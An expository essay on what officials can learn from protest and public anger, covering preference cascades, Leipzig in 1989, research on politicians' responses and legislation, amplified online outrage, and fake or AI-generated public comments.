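In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference x, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition. Publicly supporting a side brings more rewards when more people support it, and people find it unpleasant to pretend. Let S be the share of people who openly support the opposition. In the simplest version, openly supporting the opposition is worth S + x and backing the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x), so a person joins the opposition when S + x is at least 1.

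Suppose ten citizens have private preferences of 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The citizen at 1 protests alone, so S is 10%. The next two would join only if S reached 20%, so they stay quiet and the government looks secure. Then the police beat up a relative of one of them, and her preference rises from 0.8 to 0.9. She is now willing to join at 10%, and when she does, S rises to 20%. That brings in the other citizen at 0.8, which brings in the one at 0.7, and so on until all ten are protesting, although only one person's preference has changed, and only by 0.1.

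The example supports protest less than it may seem to, because a secret ballot would have been more accurate on both days. Before the beating, the lone protester made the opposition look smaller than it was, and the final crowd made it look larger, since four of the ten privately preferred the government. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot.

People have to trust that a ballot is secret, and someone who cheers at a government parade out of fear may lie to an interviewer for the same reason. If the government runs an honest survey but keeps the results secret, each unhappy citizen can go on believing that she is nearly alone. A demonstration shows other citizens, as well as officials, that people are unhappy.

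### Leipzig in 1989

In June 1953, half a million East Germans joined a revolt that the regime violently suppressed. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) reports that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until the autumn of 1989. On 25 September that year, police blocked the roads to the market after a prayer service in a crowded Leipzig church. The crowd went another way, people waiting in the side streets joined it, and about 5,000 marched along the city's ring road. According to the Runde Ecke Leipzig museum's account, *September 25, 1989*, the police did not stop the march because they were surprised.

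The marchers returned every Monday until 18 December. On 6 November there were more than 300,000 of them. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and within a year East Germany no longer existed.

Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* describes the Leipzig marches as an informational cascade, in which each public act reveals something that leads more people to act. In Kuran's model, people discover how many others are on their side, while Lohmann stresses that the marches made public hidden information about the regime itself. Both could have happened in Leipzig, and we can't tell them apart from turnout figures alone, since either would make the crowds grow.

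At the end of 1990, Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objects that these people already knew the protests had succeeded and might have answered differently if they had failed. Answering also carried no reward or penalty, whereas marching in September 1989 was risky. Lohmann's objection about hindsight applies more to questions about past beliefs than to surveys in general. A trustworthy secret ballot in 1988 would have been very informative. But East Germans did not get a free parliamentary election until March 1990, after the marches had helped bring down the government that had refused to hold one.

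### Withdrawing consent

The Leipzig marchers were also refusing to accept the regime's right to rule, a refusal that is hard to express in a vote the regime organises. Poverty alone is a poor predictor of when people reach this point. In a study of American soldiers published in 1949, Samuel Stouffer and colleagues found that military police, whose promotions were slow, were more satisfied than men in the air corps, whose promotions were fast. The military police didn't compare themselves with airmen, so they didn't feel deprived. Relative deprivation is researchers' term for the feeling of being unfairly worse off than some comparison group. The sociologist W. G. Runciman proposed in 1966 that it leads to collective action mainly when people feel that their whole group has done badly, not just that they have personally.

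van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, combined the results of 182 samples to find what goes with protest. They counted attitudes and intentions as well as actual participation.

| What people reported | Correlation with collective action |
|---|---|
| A sense of injustice, all measures | 0.35 |
| Injustice as a feeling, such as anger or resentment | 0.49 |
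| Injustice as a judgement, without the feeling | 0.34 |
| Belief that the group can succeed | 0.34 |
| Identification with the group | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.35 means differences in one thing account for about 12% of the differences in the other, and 0.49 means about 24%. So people who feel angry about an injustice are noticeably more likely to support protest than people who merely judge that something is unfair. The correlations were weaker for what people had actually done (0.21 to 0.30) than for what they intended to do. Studies that allowed conclusions about cause and effect gave similar results. *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021), a larger review, covered 403 samples and added morality as a motive.

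Given these figures, an official can reasonably treat a protest as evidence that people feel wronged, but she can't judge the size of the wrong from the size of the crowd, because hope of success and group loyalty have about as much to do with turnout. A sense of injustice was also more closely linked to protest over a sudden problem, such as a planned wind farm or higher tuition fees (0.41), than over a lasting disadvantage (0.28), so the groups who have suffered longest may protest less than their grievances would suggest.

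The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since the 1980s that people judge authorities largely by whether they listen, apply rules evenly and show respect, and that people who think a procedure is fair are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. Van Zomeren and colleagues likewise note that fair procedures typically soften people's reactions to bad outcomes. Advocates of better ballots could therefore also argue that a quadratic ballot, if riders think it is a fair way to decide, could prevent a grievance as well as measure how much they care.

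Surveys can also ask about trust and injustice directly, and many of the studies behind these correlations did so. But the researchers had to know whom the group blamed before they could ask whether that party had treated the group unfairly. A council could ask residents whether it has the right to decide about the buses, and would learn something from honest answers.

The council would learn much less if the riders rejected the ballot. Suppose they find out about the signed contract and all forty refuse to take part in the council's quadratic ballot. The count is 60 votes to none for closing the route, and an official can't tell from it whether the riders refused or didn't care. She could tell if the same forty people stood outside the town hall holding up their blank ballot papers.

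## Do officials learn from protest, and from whose?

Riders who hold up blank ballot papers outside the town hall make their refusal visible, but that achieves little if the councillors ignore it. A researcher could check whether the councillors noticed, meaning that they now think the buses matter more or understand what the riders object to. The researcher could also check whether the council changed its policy, and whether the new policy matches what residents wanted. It may not, because a council can give in to a small group that blocks the road. Political scientists have fairly good evidence about whether officials notice protests, contradictory evidence about whether they then change policy, and very little about whether the new policy matches what the public wants.

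### What politicians notice

The cleanest evidence on whether officials notice protest comes from an experiment on politicians. In the spring of 2015, Wouters and Walgrave (*Demonstrating Power*, 2017) showed invented television news reports to 269 Belgian politicians, including 251 members of the national and regional parliaments and 12 ministers. Each politician watched two one-minute reports about a march in Brussels for a faster and clearer asylum procedure. The demand was always the same, but the reports differed in four features that the sociologist Charles Tilly thought made protests persuasive.

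The marches differed in four features, which Tilly called worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. The marchers were either peaceful or broke shop windows. Either they all came about asylum or some came to call for peace in Syria. There were either more than 5,000 of them or about 500. They had either marched ten days earlier and planned to march again the following week, or had no further plans.

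After each report, the politicians gave ratings from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each feature raised the average rating. An asterisk marks differences that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

| Feature of the march | Importance of the issue | Agreement with the marchers | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| United | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
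| Peaceful | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Committed | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

A march with all four features scored 6.4 for agreement, and a march with none scored 5.3. The politicians' existing views mattered far more. The model predicts an agreement score of 8.6 for the politician most favourable to asylum seekers and 2.4 for the least favourable. The four features seemed to raise agreement about equally among politicians of the left and the right.

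Commitment is the feature closest to a costly signal, and it had the weakest effect overall. This could mean that politicians count marchers more readily than they judge how much each has given up. But the reports conveyed commitment only by mentioning earlier and later marches and by showing one marcher with a megaphone and another shaking a fist, which are much weaker signs of commitment than a hunger strike. The result for size is also ambiguous, because the report of a large march added that turnout was higher than expected. The experiment therefore can't show whether politicians responded to the total turnout or only to the excess over the usual crowd, as Lohmann's ideal leader would.

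Every politician in the experiment saw a protest, so the results compare kinds of protest and can't show whether a protest is better than none. The agreement score came from questions about "the demonstrators in this clip", so a politician could give window-breakers a low score without changing her mind about asylum. The politicians also all knew the reports were fictional.

A later Belgian experiment gave a different ranking. Leuschner (2024) presented 1,003 local politicians with protests that varied in size, peacefulness and how easily officials could act on the demand. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests, while large protests mainly influenced their party's agenda. Both experiments suggest that politicians penalise disorder, but their results differ on how much size matters.

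Outside an experiment, protesters also have to get on the news. Clara Vandeweerdt, discussing research on climate activism in a University of Copenhagen article (2025), said that even a large peaceful march struggles to attract media coverage. She said that disruptive protest provokes some backlash but raises awareness by significantly more. Wouters and Walgrave gave every march a minute of national television, so the politicians in their experiment could not overlook the peaceful ones. Protesters may therefore have to choose between behaviour that gets them noticed and behaviour that makes politicians sympathetic.

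Clear demands help in real legislatures too. *Loud and Clear* (Fassiotto and Soule, 2017) used data on American women's protests from 1961 to 1995 to explain how much attention Congress paid. It confirmed earlier findings that stronger protest signals matter, and found that focused messages were more likely to have an effect than unfocused ones. In the Belgian experiment, unity mattered even though no Belgian politician opposes peace in Syria, so the marchers who raised it probably lost support by making the message less clear. A busy legislator's preference for clear messages is understandable, but it works against people in Carmita Wood's position, who know that something is wrong before they can say what it is.

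### Whose protest counts

Research on public policy often finds that officials listen most to people with money and connections, but Gause (2020), in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, argues that protest is an exception. She compared *New York Times* reports of protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties with roll-call votes in the 102nd to 104th US Congresses (1991 to 1996). Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of people who protested than of people who didn't. Among protesters, they were more likely to support racial and ethnic minorities, people on low incomes and grassroots groups than groups with more resources.

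Her explanation is that legislators want to be re-elected, so they need to know which issues their constituents care about enough to vote on. Protest is better evidence of this when it comes from people who find it hard to protest. Suppose a council thinks that one in four people in any group cares intensely about the buses. Among healthy retired residents, 80% of those who care intensely turn out to protest, and so do 40% of the rest. Among dialysis patients, only 20% of those who care intensely turn out, and so do 2% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the council should think there is a 40% chance that a retired protester cares intensely, and a 77% chance that a patient who protests does. It should also remember that four out of five patients who care intensely did not protest.

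According to UC San Diego's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, Gause found that lawmakers were 46% more likely to support a demand if the protesters were Black rather than white, 40% more likely if they were Latino rather than white, and 32% more likely if they had low rather than higher incomes. Gause's book, *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, adds that a legislator's party, race or electoral vulnerability changes the size of this response but seldom its direction.

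The main weakness is that Gause could study only protests that a national newspaper reported. If poor people's marches have to be bigger or more dramatic to get into the *New York Times*, some of the apparent advantage of having few resources may come from the size or drama of the marches in her data. The votes also concern only a few issues in one decade. And the advantage exists only for groups that manage to protest, so poor people could still have less influence overall.

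If Gause is right, officials should infer less from each marcher when the crowd is well-off. Vergano reports in *U.S. Protesters Increasingly Reject Political Violence, 'No Kings' Survey Finds* that most participants surveyed at one of the recent No Kings marches, the mass demonstrations against President Trump, were female, highly educated, white and middle-aged. Such people can usually spare a Saturday more easily than a shift worker can. But the marches are also very large, and Gause's argument is about how much each person's attendance reveals, so it gives no reason to ignore them. Some of the president's supporters dismiss them anyway. According to The Spokesman-Review's *The No Kings protests keep growing. Are they having an impact?*, House Speaker Mike Johnson has called them "hate America rallies".

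### Do the laws change?

A legislator can notice a protest, and even vote with the protesters, without any change in what the legislature passes. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020), in *The public, the protester, and the bill*, looked for changes in legislation in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States over almost 40 years. They calculated the share of each year's laws that dealt with each topic, such as health, housing or defence. They did the same for protests and for survey answers about the most important problem facing the country. This gave them 1,111 cases, each covering one topic in one country in one year.

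They then tested whether public concern and protest predicted changes in a topic's share of the laws. Public concern did. If the share of people naming a topic as the most important problem was 10 points higher, the topic's share of the laws rose by about 0.6 points more the following year. Protest had no detectable direct effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. The margin of error allows a positive effect about half as strong as that of public concern, but not one of equal strength.

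When Bernardi and colleagues examined the topics separately, they found a direct positive effect of protest only for social welfare. For education, housing and unemployment, the public's priorities had more effect on legislation when there was also more protest. A few of these results could be due to chance, since testing 12 topics in two ways should produce about one false positive. But the four topics form a coherent group, since they all affect people's daily lives.

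This result doesn't contradict Gause's as directly as it may seem. She studied which side legislators took when they voted, while Bernardi and colleagues counted the laws on each topic. In their count, a law that cuts housing benefits is the same as one that raises them, and protesters who defeat a bill would appear to have reduced the legislature's attention to their issue. Protest might also work by making the public more concerned, a possibility that Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis would then attribute the effect to the public concern measured in surveys, even though protest caused it.

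More recent evidence casts doubt on that indirect route. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, used a database of 110,000 American protest events to identify 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including gun control, climate change, immigration and women's rights. They tracked tweets, Google searches and large surveys before and after each wave began, and compared counties with more protests to counties with fewer. Protests set off a burst of online interest that faded within two weeks, but in most cases they had no measurable effect on people's opinions or voting intentions.

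A revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, adds data on the policies that politicians proposed and adopted, and finds minimal effects on these too. The exception is the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after police killed George Floyd in 2020. Those protests increased both support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Women's March of January 2017 drew more people. Gethin and Pons think rule-breaking protests have more effect than orderly ones. But the killing also received unusually heavy news coverage, and with only one exception among 14 waves, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

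The measured effect of the Black Lives Matter protests also depends on which policy a researcher examines. *Defended or defunded?*, a study of state legislation and the 300 largest American cities, found that the protests had no effect on city police budgets overall and were counterproductive in some cities, but led states to adopt police reforms. New York and Austin cut their police budgets after the protests, then restored them a year later, according to The Spokesman-Review. After the 2014 police killings of Michael Brown and Tamir Rice and the protests that year, state legislatures passed 12 times as many police reform bills in 2015 as in 2013, according to Good Authority's *Will the Floyd protests lead to police reform?*. That count alone can't separate the effect of the protests from the effect of the killings and the news coverage of them.

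### A sunny day for the Tea Party

A problem in most of this research is that protests are larger where more people already agree with them. A legislator from such a place who votes the protesters' way may just be following local opinion. Researchers therefore look for something that changes the size of a crowd without changing what people think, and they often use rain.

On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement that opposed the federal government's spending. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained that day with places where rain was equally likely but did not fall. Any later difference between them should come from the rallies.

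Where the day of the rallies was dry, the local movement was stronger afterwards and more people voted Republican in the 2010 elections. Where the share of the population at the rallies was 0.1 percentage points higher, the Republican share of the vote was 1.9 points higher. Members of Congress voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts, and Democratic members were more likely to retire where the day had been dry.

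This is some of the best evidence that a protest can change policy, but it fits poorly with the idea that officials learn from protest. People in dry and wet districts held much the same opinions that morning, and the dry districts had bigger crowds only because of the weather. An official who took a bigger crowd as proof of stronger feeling was wrong, and polls and letters should have gradually corrected her. But Madestam and colleagues found no sign that the effect on members of Congress shrank over time. They conclude that the rallies did more than reveal existing views. People met there, formed local groups and persuaded their neighbours, so by 2010 the dry districts really were more conservative.

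The rain method is reliable only if rain affects elections through the rallies and in no other way. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies, collected 194 other things that weather might affect, and showed that plausible direct effects are often large enough to overturn published results. Madestam and colleagues partly address this problem by repeating their test with rain on other dates from 1980 to 2008. None of those dates produced an effect as large, which makes a fluke unlikely. But rain may also have made the rallies shorter and gloomier, so the effect may not come from attendance alone.

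The Tea Party result is also hard to reconcile with the small effects that Gethin and Pons found. This may be because the Tea Party rallies left behind local groups that kept meeting, whereas Gethin and Pons describe many recent protests as spontaneous and without stable leadership. All 14 of the protest waves they studied were liberal, so their results can't be compared with those of a conservative movement. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections*, an older study of 30 years of data by Daniel Gillion and Sarah Soule found that both liberal and conservative protests could shift enough votes to decide an election. Politicians who believe this have a reason to watch protests even if they learn nothing from them about the merits of a policy.

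Protest can also turn the public against the protesters. *Do Protests Work?*, an online review of natural experiments, describes Omar Wasow's finding that peaceful and violent Black protest in the 1960s moved opinion in different directions, which he attributes largely to press coverage. When police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers, news reports tended to present the issue in ways that favored the marchers, and support for civil rights grew. Reports on violence by protesters focused on disorder, and opinion moved towards politicians who promised to restore order. Gethin and Pons likewise found that recent protests caused little backlash unless they became violent.

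Polls can mislead an official who wants to learn from protest. The same grievance may lie behind a riot in one city and a peaceful march in the next, but the polls a month later may point in opposite directions. If she judges by those polls whether the protesters had a point, she will mostly learn how the press covered the protests.

### Did people get what they wanted?

When a policy changes after a protest, researchers still have to decide whose wishes to compare it with. Suppose the forty riders march and the council keeps the bus route. A researcher who compares the decision with a poll will conclude that the protest overrode the majority, while one who adds up the gains and losses will conclude that the protest improved the decision.

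Bernardi and colleagues describe their finding as reassuring for people who worry that protest lets a loud minority override a silent majority. That holds if the survey is the right standard, but a survey question about the country's most important problem counts a person who is mildly worried about housing the same as one who is about to lose her home. If protest matters because it shows how much people care, a legislature that follows only the survey may miss that information.

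Gause comes closest to testing whether policy matches what people want, because she looked at whether legislators took the protesters' side, not only whether they addressed the issue. But she compared votes with what the protesters wanted, and other people in the district may not have wanted the same things, or wanted them as strongly. In the Tea Party case, what voters wanted changed. Policy in the dry districts may have matched what voters wanted in November 2010 better than what they had wanted before the rallies.

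Officials may also respond mainly to protests they already agree with. In a separate study of Swedish local politicians, Leuschner (2024) proposed that they do this because a protest, unlike an election, gives them no mandate, and demands close to their own views are easier to justify to colleagues and voters. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the Belgian experiment, where politicians' existing views outweighed everything the marchers did. If it is correct, protest would mostly speed up what officials already wanted to do, and would have the least effect where they are most mistaken.

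A better test would measure what people wanted, and how strongly, before the protests. For 2020, that would require a survey of residents in the same 300 cities from early that year, with separate questions about police budgets and police conduct. If most residents wanted officers to behave better but didn't want fewer of them, reforming the police without changing their budgets was close to what people wanted. If the residents whom the police stopped most often cared far more about the budgets than everyone else did, that response may have been a way of ignoring them.

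## When does public anger mislead?

A council that relies on its angriest residents to learn what the town wants can get it wrong even if all of them are sincere, because the people with the most to lose may not be among them. Social media feeds can also amplify anger, companies can fake it, and people can pretend to be angry because it gets results. Some real anger rests on a false belief or serves an unjust cause. Officials should ignore a small part of this anger, but more often they should keep listening and draw a different conclusion from it.

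### Who gets heard

In *Voice and Equality* (1995), the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady explained why some Americans take part in politics much more than others. Taking part requires time, money and civic skills, such as writing a clear letter or running a meeting. People learn these skills at school, in churches and in jobs that involve organising, so a lawyer gets practice that a cleaner doesn't. People are also more likely to take part if politics interests them and if somebody asks them to. Letters to a council therefore come disproportionately from educated, well-off residents.

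If the council knows roughly how likely people in each group are to turn out, it can correct for this. In the earlier example, 80% of the retired residents who care intensely about the buses protest, but only 20% of the dialysis patients who care as much do. If 40 of these retired residents and 10 of these patients turn up, there are probably about 50 in each group (40 ÷ 0.8 and 10 ÷ 0.2). Gause's finding that legislators respond more to protesters with few resources suggests that some politicians already make a rough version of this correction. The correction fails when nobody from a group turns up. If only five patients care intensely, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them will protest. The council couldn't tell this from indifference, so it would have to ask the patients directly.

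Some people hide their anger because showing it is dangerous for them. In *The Anger Gap* (2019), the political scientist Davin Phoenix reports that Black Americans are less likely than white Americans to say that politics makes them angry, and that anger does less to draw them into ordinary political activity. One reason is that others tend to treat an angry Black person as a threat. Another is that people who never expected fair treatment may feel resigned when they don't get it. Officials who send help to the neighbourhoods that write the angriest letters will favour places where residents feel safe showing anger. Polls may miss hidden anger too, but officials can also check how people are treated, for example by comparing how often buses fail to arrive in each neighbourhood.

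### Anger on a feed

The audience affects how much anger people express online. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage in tweets. They defined it as feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt about a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people to see whether users expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets got more likes and shares.

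Users expressed slightly more outrage after their earlier outrage drew more likes and shares. If that feedback doubled, the model predicted 2–3% more outrage the next day, so a person who would have posted 100 outraged tweets would post two or three more. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. Users whose networks were more politically extreme also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, though outraged people may choose such networks.

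Two experiments with 120 participants each tested for cause and effect. In one, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Their goal was to collect likes, and outraged tweets earned more. When most of the 12 tweets were outraged, the odds were nearly 5 to 1 that a participant's first choice was outraged too. When all 12 were neutral, the odds were 1.7 to 1 in favour of a neutral tweet. Both groups then chose outrage more often as the likes came in. Because participants picked from ready-made tweets, their choices are evidence of what they thought the audience wanted, but very weak evidence of what they felt. Brady and colleagues stress that they measured expressions of outrage, not the emotion.

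Readers make the error larger. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they posted, and asked other people to judge this from the tweets. The observers consistently thought the posters were more outraged than the posters said they were. Posters may play down their anger when a researcher asks, which would account for some of the gap. But the gap was also bigger among observers who spent more time on social media learning about politics, as many political staffers do. In further experiments, people who overestimated the outrage of individuals went on to overestimate the anger and extremism of whole groups.

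The software that decides which posts people see can also amplify anger. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking, which favoured posts likely to attract clicks, shares and likes, with a feed that put the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking showed people more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility to the other political side. They also found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. A ranking based on what users said they wanted contained less anger, though it might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. According to 404 Media (2026), a newer study found that the feed on X, as Twitter is now called, still puts engagement first.

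A feed like this is an optimizing system that amplifies anger as it optimizes for its target, but feeds can have other targets. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built a feed that gave less prominence to the most prolific posters and to toxic posts. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

Despite these findings, an official should still pay attention to online anger, since most of the tweeters felt something and may have had good reason to. But she shouldn't use the trending list to measure how many people are angry or how angry they are. If the bus route is trending, she can ask a random sample of residents about it.

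### Comments that nobody wrote

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster delivery. The public consultation drew more than 22 million comments, a record. New York state investigators found nearly 18 million of them to be fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

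Fake comments to the FCC supported both sides of the debate over repealing net neutrality. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. A 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit 7.7 million against it, and investigators never traced the source of another 1.6 million on the same side. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the industry group had hired firms to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but the firms made up comments and attached real people's names. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. But internal documents showed that the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

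The fake comments to the FCC were almost evenly divided, with 9.3 million against repeal and 8.5 million for it. The comments people wrote themselves were much more one-sided. For *Filtering Out the Bots*, Singel (2018) identified about 800,000 comments with unique wording and read 1,000 of them by hand. All but three opposed repeal (Education Week, 2018). People who write their own letter to a regulator are unusual, so this doesn't mean that 99.7% of Americans opposed repeal. But nearly all of this anger was on one side, and an official who dismissed the whole docket as spam would have missed it.

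Counting only the unique comments would also be a mistake. According to Vice, Singel cautioned that not all comments sent through online campaigns are fake. If about 4 million of the 22 million were genuine and 800,000 of those were unique, about 3 million people signed someone else's wording. Officials can fairly count a form letter as one argument, but the signatures are still some evidence of how many people agree with it.

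It is harder to tell whether the comments in more recent campaigns are genuine. In June 2025, air regulators in Southern California voted 7 to 5 against rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. Most items on their agenda draw fewer than ten. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, carried by Government Technology, traced the emailed comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign.

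Even if the five replies were a random sample, three disowned letters out of five would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 100 replies and the same proportion, the range would be roughly 50% to 70%. The regulators therefore had good reason for suspicion but no estimate of how many real opponents there were.

Software can also attribute to real people things they never said. In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, urging them to ask the state's attorney general to stop fighting Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The group won't name its donors, according to The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026), but it denies being a corporate front and says hundreds of real people are taking part. Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposes the merger,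 tried the group's letter-writing tool, typing a sentence that thanked the attorney general for working to block the merger. According to her account, *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (Antell, 2026), the tool drafted a letter in her name that described a spell of unemployment she had never mentioned and asked him to drop his opposition. She could read the draft before sending it, and this was one test by a critic. But if a supporter of the merger had sent such a letter, the name and opinion would have been real, while the hardship, which an official would most want to know about, would have been invented.

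Agencies can no longer rely on matching text to find mass comment campaigns. *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of US rulemaking records for testing AI systems, groups comments whose wording is nearly identical. It warns that campaigns increasingly paraphrase their letters or have AI rewrite them, which defeats this method. An agency that counts distinct comments may then count one campaign thousands of times.

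### When a letter costs nothing

Broadband for America paid about 50 cents per fake comment. At that price, two hundred furious letters about a bus route would cost about $100, and AI makes them even cheaper. In the earlier example, a flood of letters raised the council's belief in serious harm from 20% to 33%, because the council expected a flood in 60% of harmful cases and 30% of harmless ones. If there is also an 80% chance that somebody will pay for a flood whatever the route does, a flood arrives in 92% of harmful cases and 86% of harmless ones, and the council's belief should rise only from 20% to 21%. Real letter writers may be as angry as before, but the council can no longer tell whether any of the letters came from them.

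Something similar has happened to job applications. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term work, after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. A tailored letter had shown that an applicant was able and willing to make an effort. Once software could write one, employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories.

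Officials can look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as details they can check. A letter reporting that the new stop is across four lanes of traffic from the dialysis clinic is useful whether a person or a machine wrote it. To learn how many people care, and not only whether the route does harm, officials also need evidence that the writers are real.

In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon says that public engagement relies on people making some effort to show their opinion. He asks how he can know what matters to the public if AI removes that effort. The obvious way to restore it is to make commenting harder, but this brings back the problem of unequal access. A planner in the same article points out that online comments let carers, shift workers and disabled people take part. If the council accepts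 only comments made in person, it will keep out fake comments but also people who can't attend, such as a woman on dialysis.

Cabaldon responded with SB 1159, which the governor signed in September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the law makes it illegal in California to knowingly use AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments as long as they don't send far more than an ordinary person would, a protection that an earlier version did not spell out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) records that two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that it would hinder participation and do little about fraud. The same document notes that AI can be especially valuable to people with disabilities who want to comment. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service's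 *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* reports a clear rise in people using AI to draft complaints about banks and other financial firms. So officials can't treat fluent, machine-like prose as a sign of fraud, since someone with a real grievance and poor English has good reason to use AI.

A better check is for the council to phone a random sample of the people who wrote in, and to keep trying until most of them answer. This puts the work of checking on the council instead of the writers. The council should discard letters whose supposed authors say they didn't write them, and use the share that were real to estimate how many of the remaining letters are real.

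### When anger pays

Even if every protester is real, officials can change how much anger they see by rewarding it. Suppose joining a protest is a sacrifice of 0.5 and raises a person's chance of getting her way by 0.25. She gains by going only if she values the result at more than 2. If a nervous council starts to give way more easily, so that joining raises her chance by 0.5, anyone who values the result at more than 1 will go. The crowd grows although nobody is angrier, and its typical member now cares less. A council that takes the growth as a sign of rising anger may give way more easily still.

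The best argument for refusing to respond to anger at all is that responding teaches people to escalate, but researchers have more evidence about likes than about concessions. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Brady and colleagues. In the second experiment, one group earned more likes for outraged tweets and the other earned more for neutral ones, and each group learned to post more of whatever its audience rewarded. This suggests that responding to calm complaints could help prevent escalation. If a council ignores calm letters but the mayor meets with people who block a road, residents will learn to block roads, and the council will be partly responsible.

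Ignoring angry people would remove this incentive, but it would also punish those who are angry for good reason and leave people whose polite letters failed with nothing else to try. An official can instead consider anger when choosing what to investigate, then base her concessions on what she finds. But she has time for only a few investigations, so getting one is still a reward. She could reduce that advantage by also investigating a random sample of calm complaints each month, just as thoroughly.

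### Sincere anger about something false

Real people can be sincerely angry about something that didn't happen. Brady and colleagues trained their software on tweets about several episodes, including two that involved videos. In January 2019, a video appeared to show white high school students in "Make America Great Again" hats harassing a Native American man in Washington. Later footage suggested that the encounter was more complicated, and several news outlets issued retractions. In April 2017, another video showed a passenger injured as he was forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines plane, and that account held up. Outrage appeared in 26% of the sampled tweets about the students and 20% of those about the airline. The samples were small and covered different events, so the difference means little, but an official couldn't have told from the amount of outrage which story was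 accurate.

False beliefs about policy are common too. Many French people, for example, overestimated how much they would lose under a carbon tax whose revenue the government paid back. The remedy is to check whether the belief is true. If the riders are furious because they wrongly think the new bus won't stop at the clinic, the council can correct them. It should also ask why they thought so, because it may never have told them about the stop, or they may have learned not to trust its promises.

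Anger can also be based on accurate facts and still serve an unjust cause. In the town of sixty taxpayers and forty riders, keeping the bus route produced 80 units of welfare and closing it produced 60. If the riders are mostly migrants, and each taxpayer would gain another 0.5 units from seeing fewer of them in the neighbourhood, the total for closing rises to 90. A planner who counts every satisfaction would then close the route because of the taxpayers' prejudice.

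Harsanyi, who defended adding up utilities, wanted to prevent this. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully, and leaving out antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Planners would then drop the extra 0.5 and keep the route. The philosopher Robert Goodin called this filtering "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay with that title. A society can also stop a spiteful majority by giving people rights that no total can override. Goodin defended filtering the preferences themselves, arguing that we count preferences out of respect for people, and that such respect is a poor reason to count a wish to degrade somebody. He added that people launder their own preferences in public debate, where they have to offer reasons others could accept.

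At a public meeting, the sixty would talk about taxes and leave out the migrants, but their dislike of the migrants could still make them louder and more numerous than the tax saving alone would. The planner can't directly correct for a motive she never hears about, but she can estimate what the tax saving is worth to people in similar towns without migrants, and be suspicious if the local anger is far greater than that would explain.

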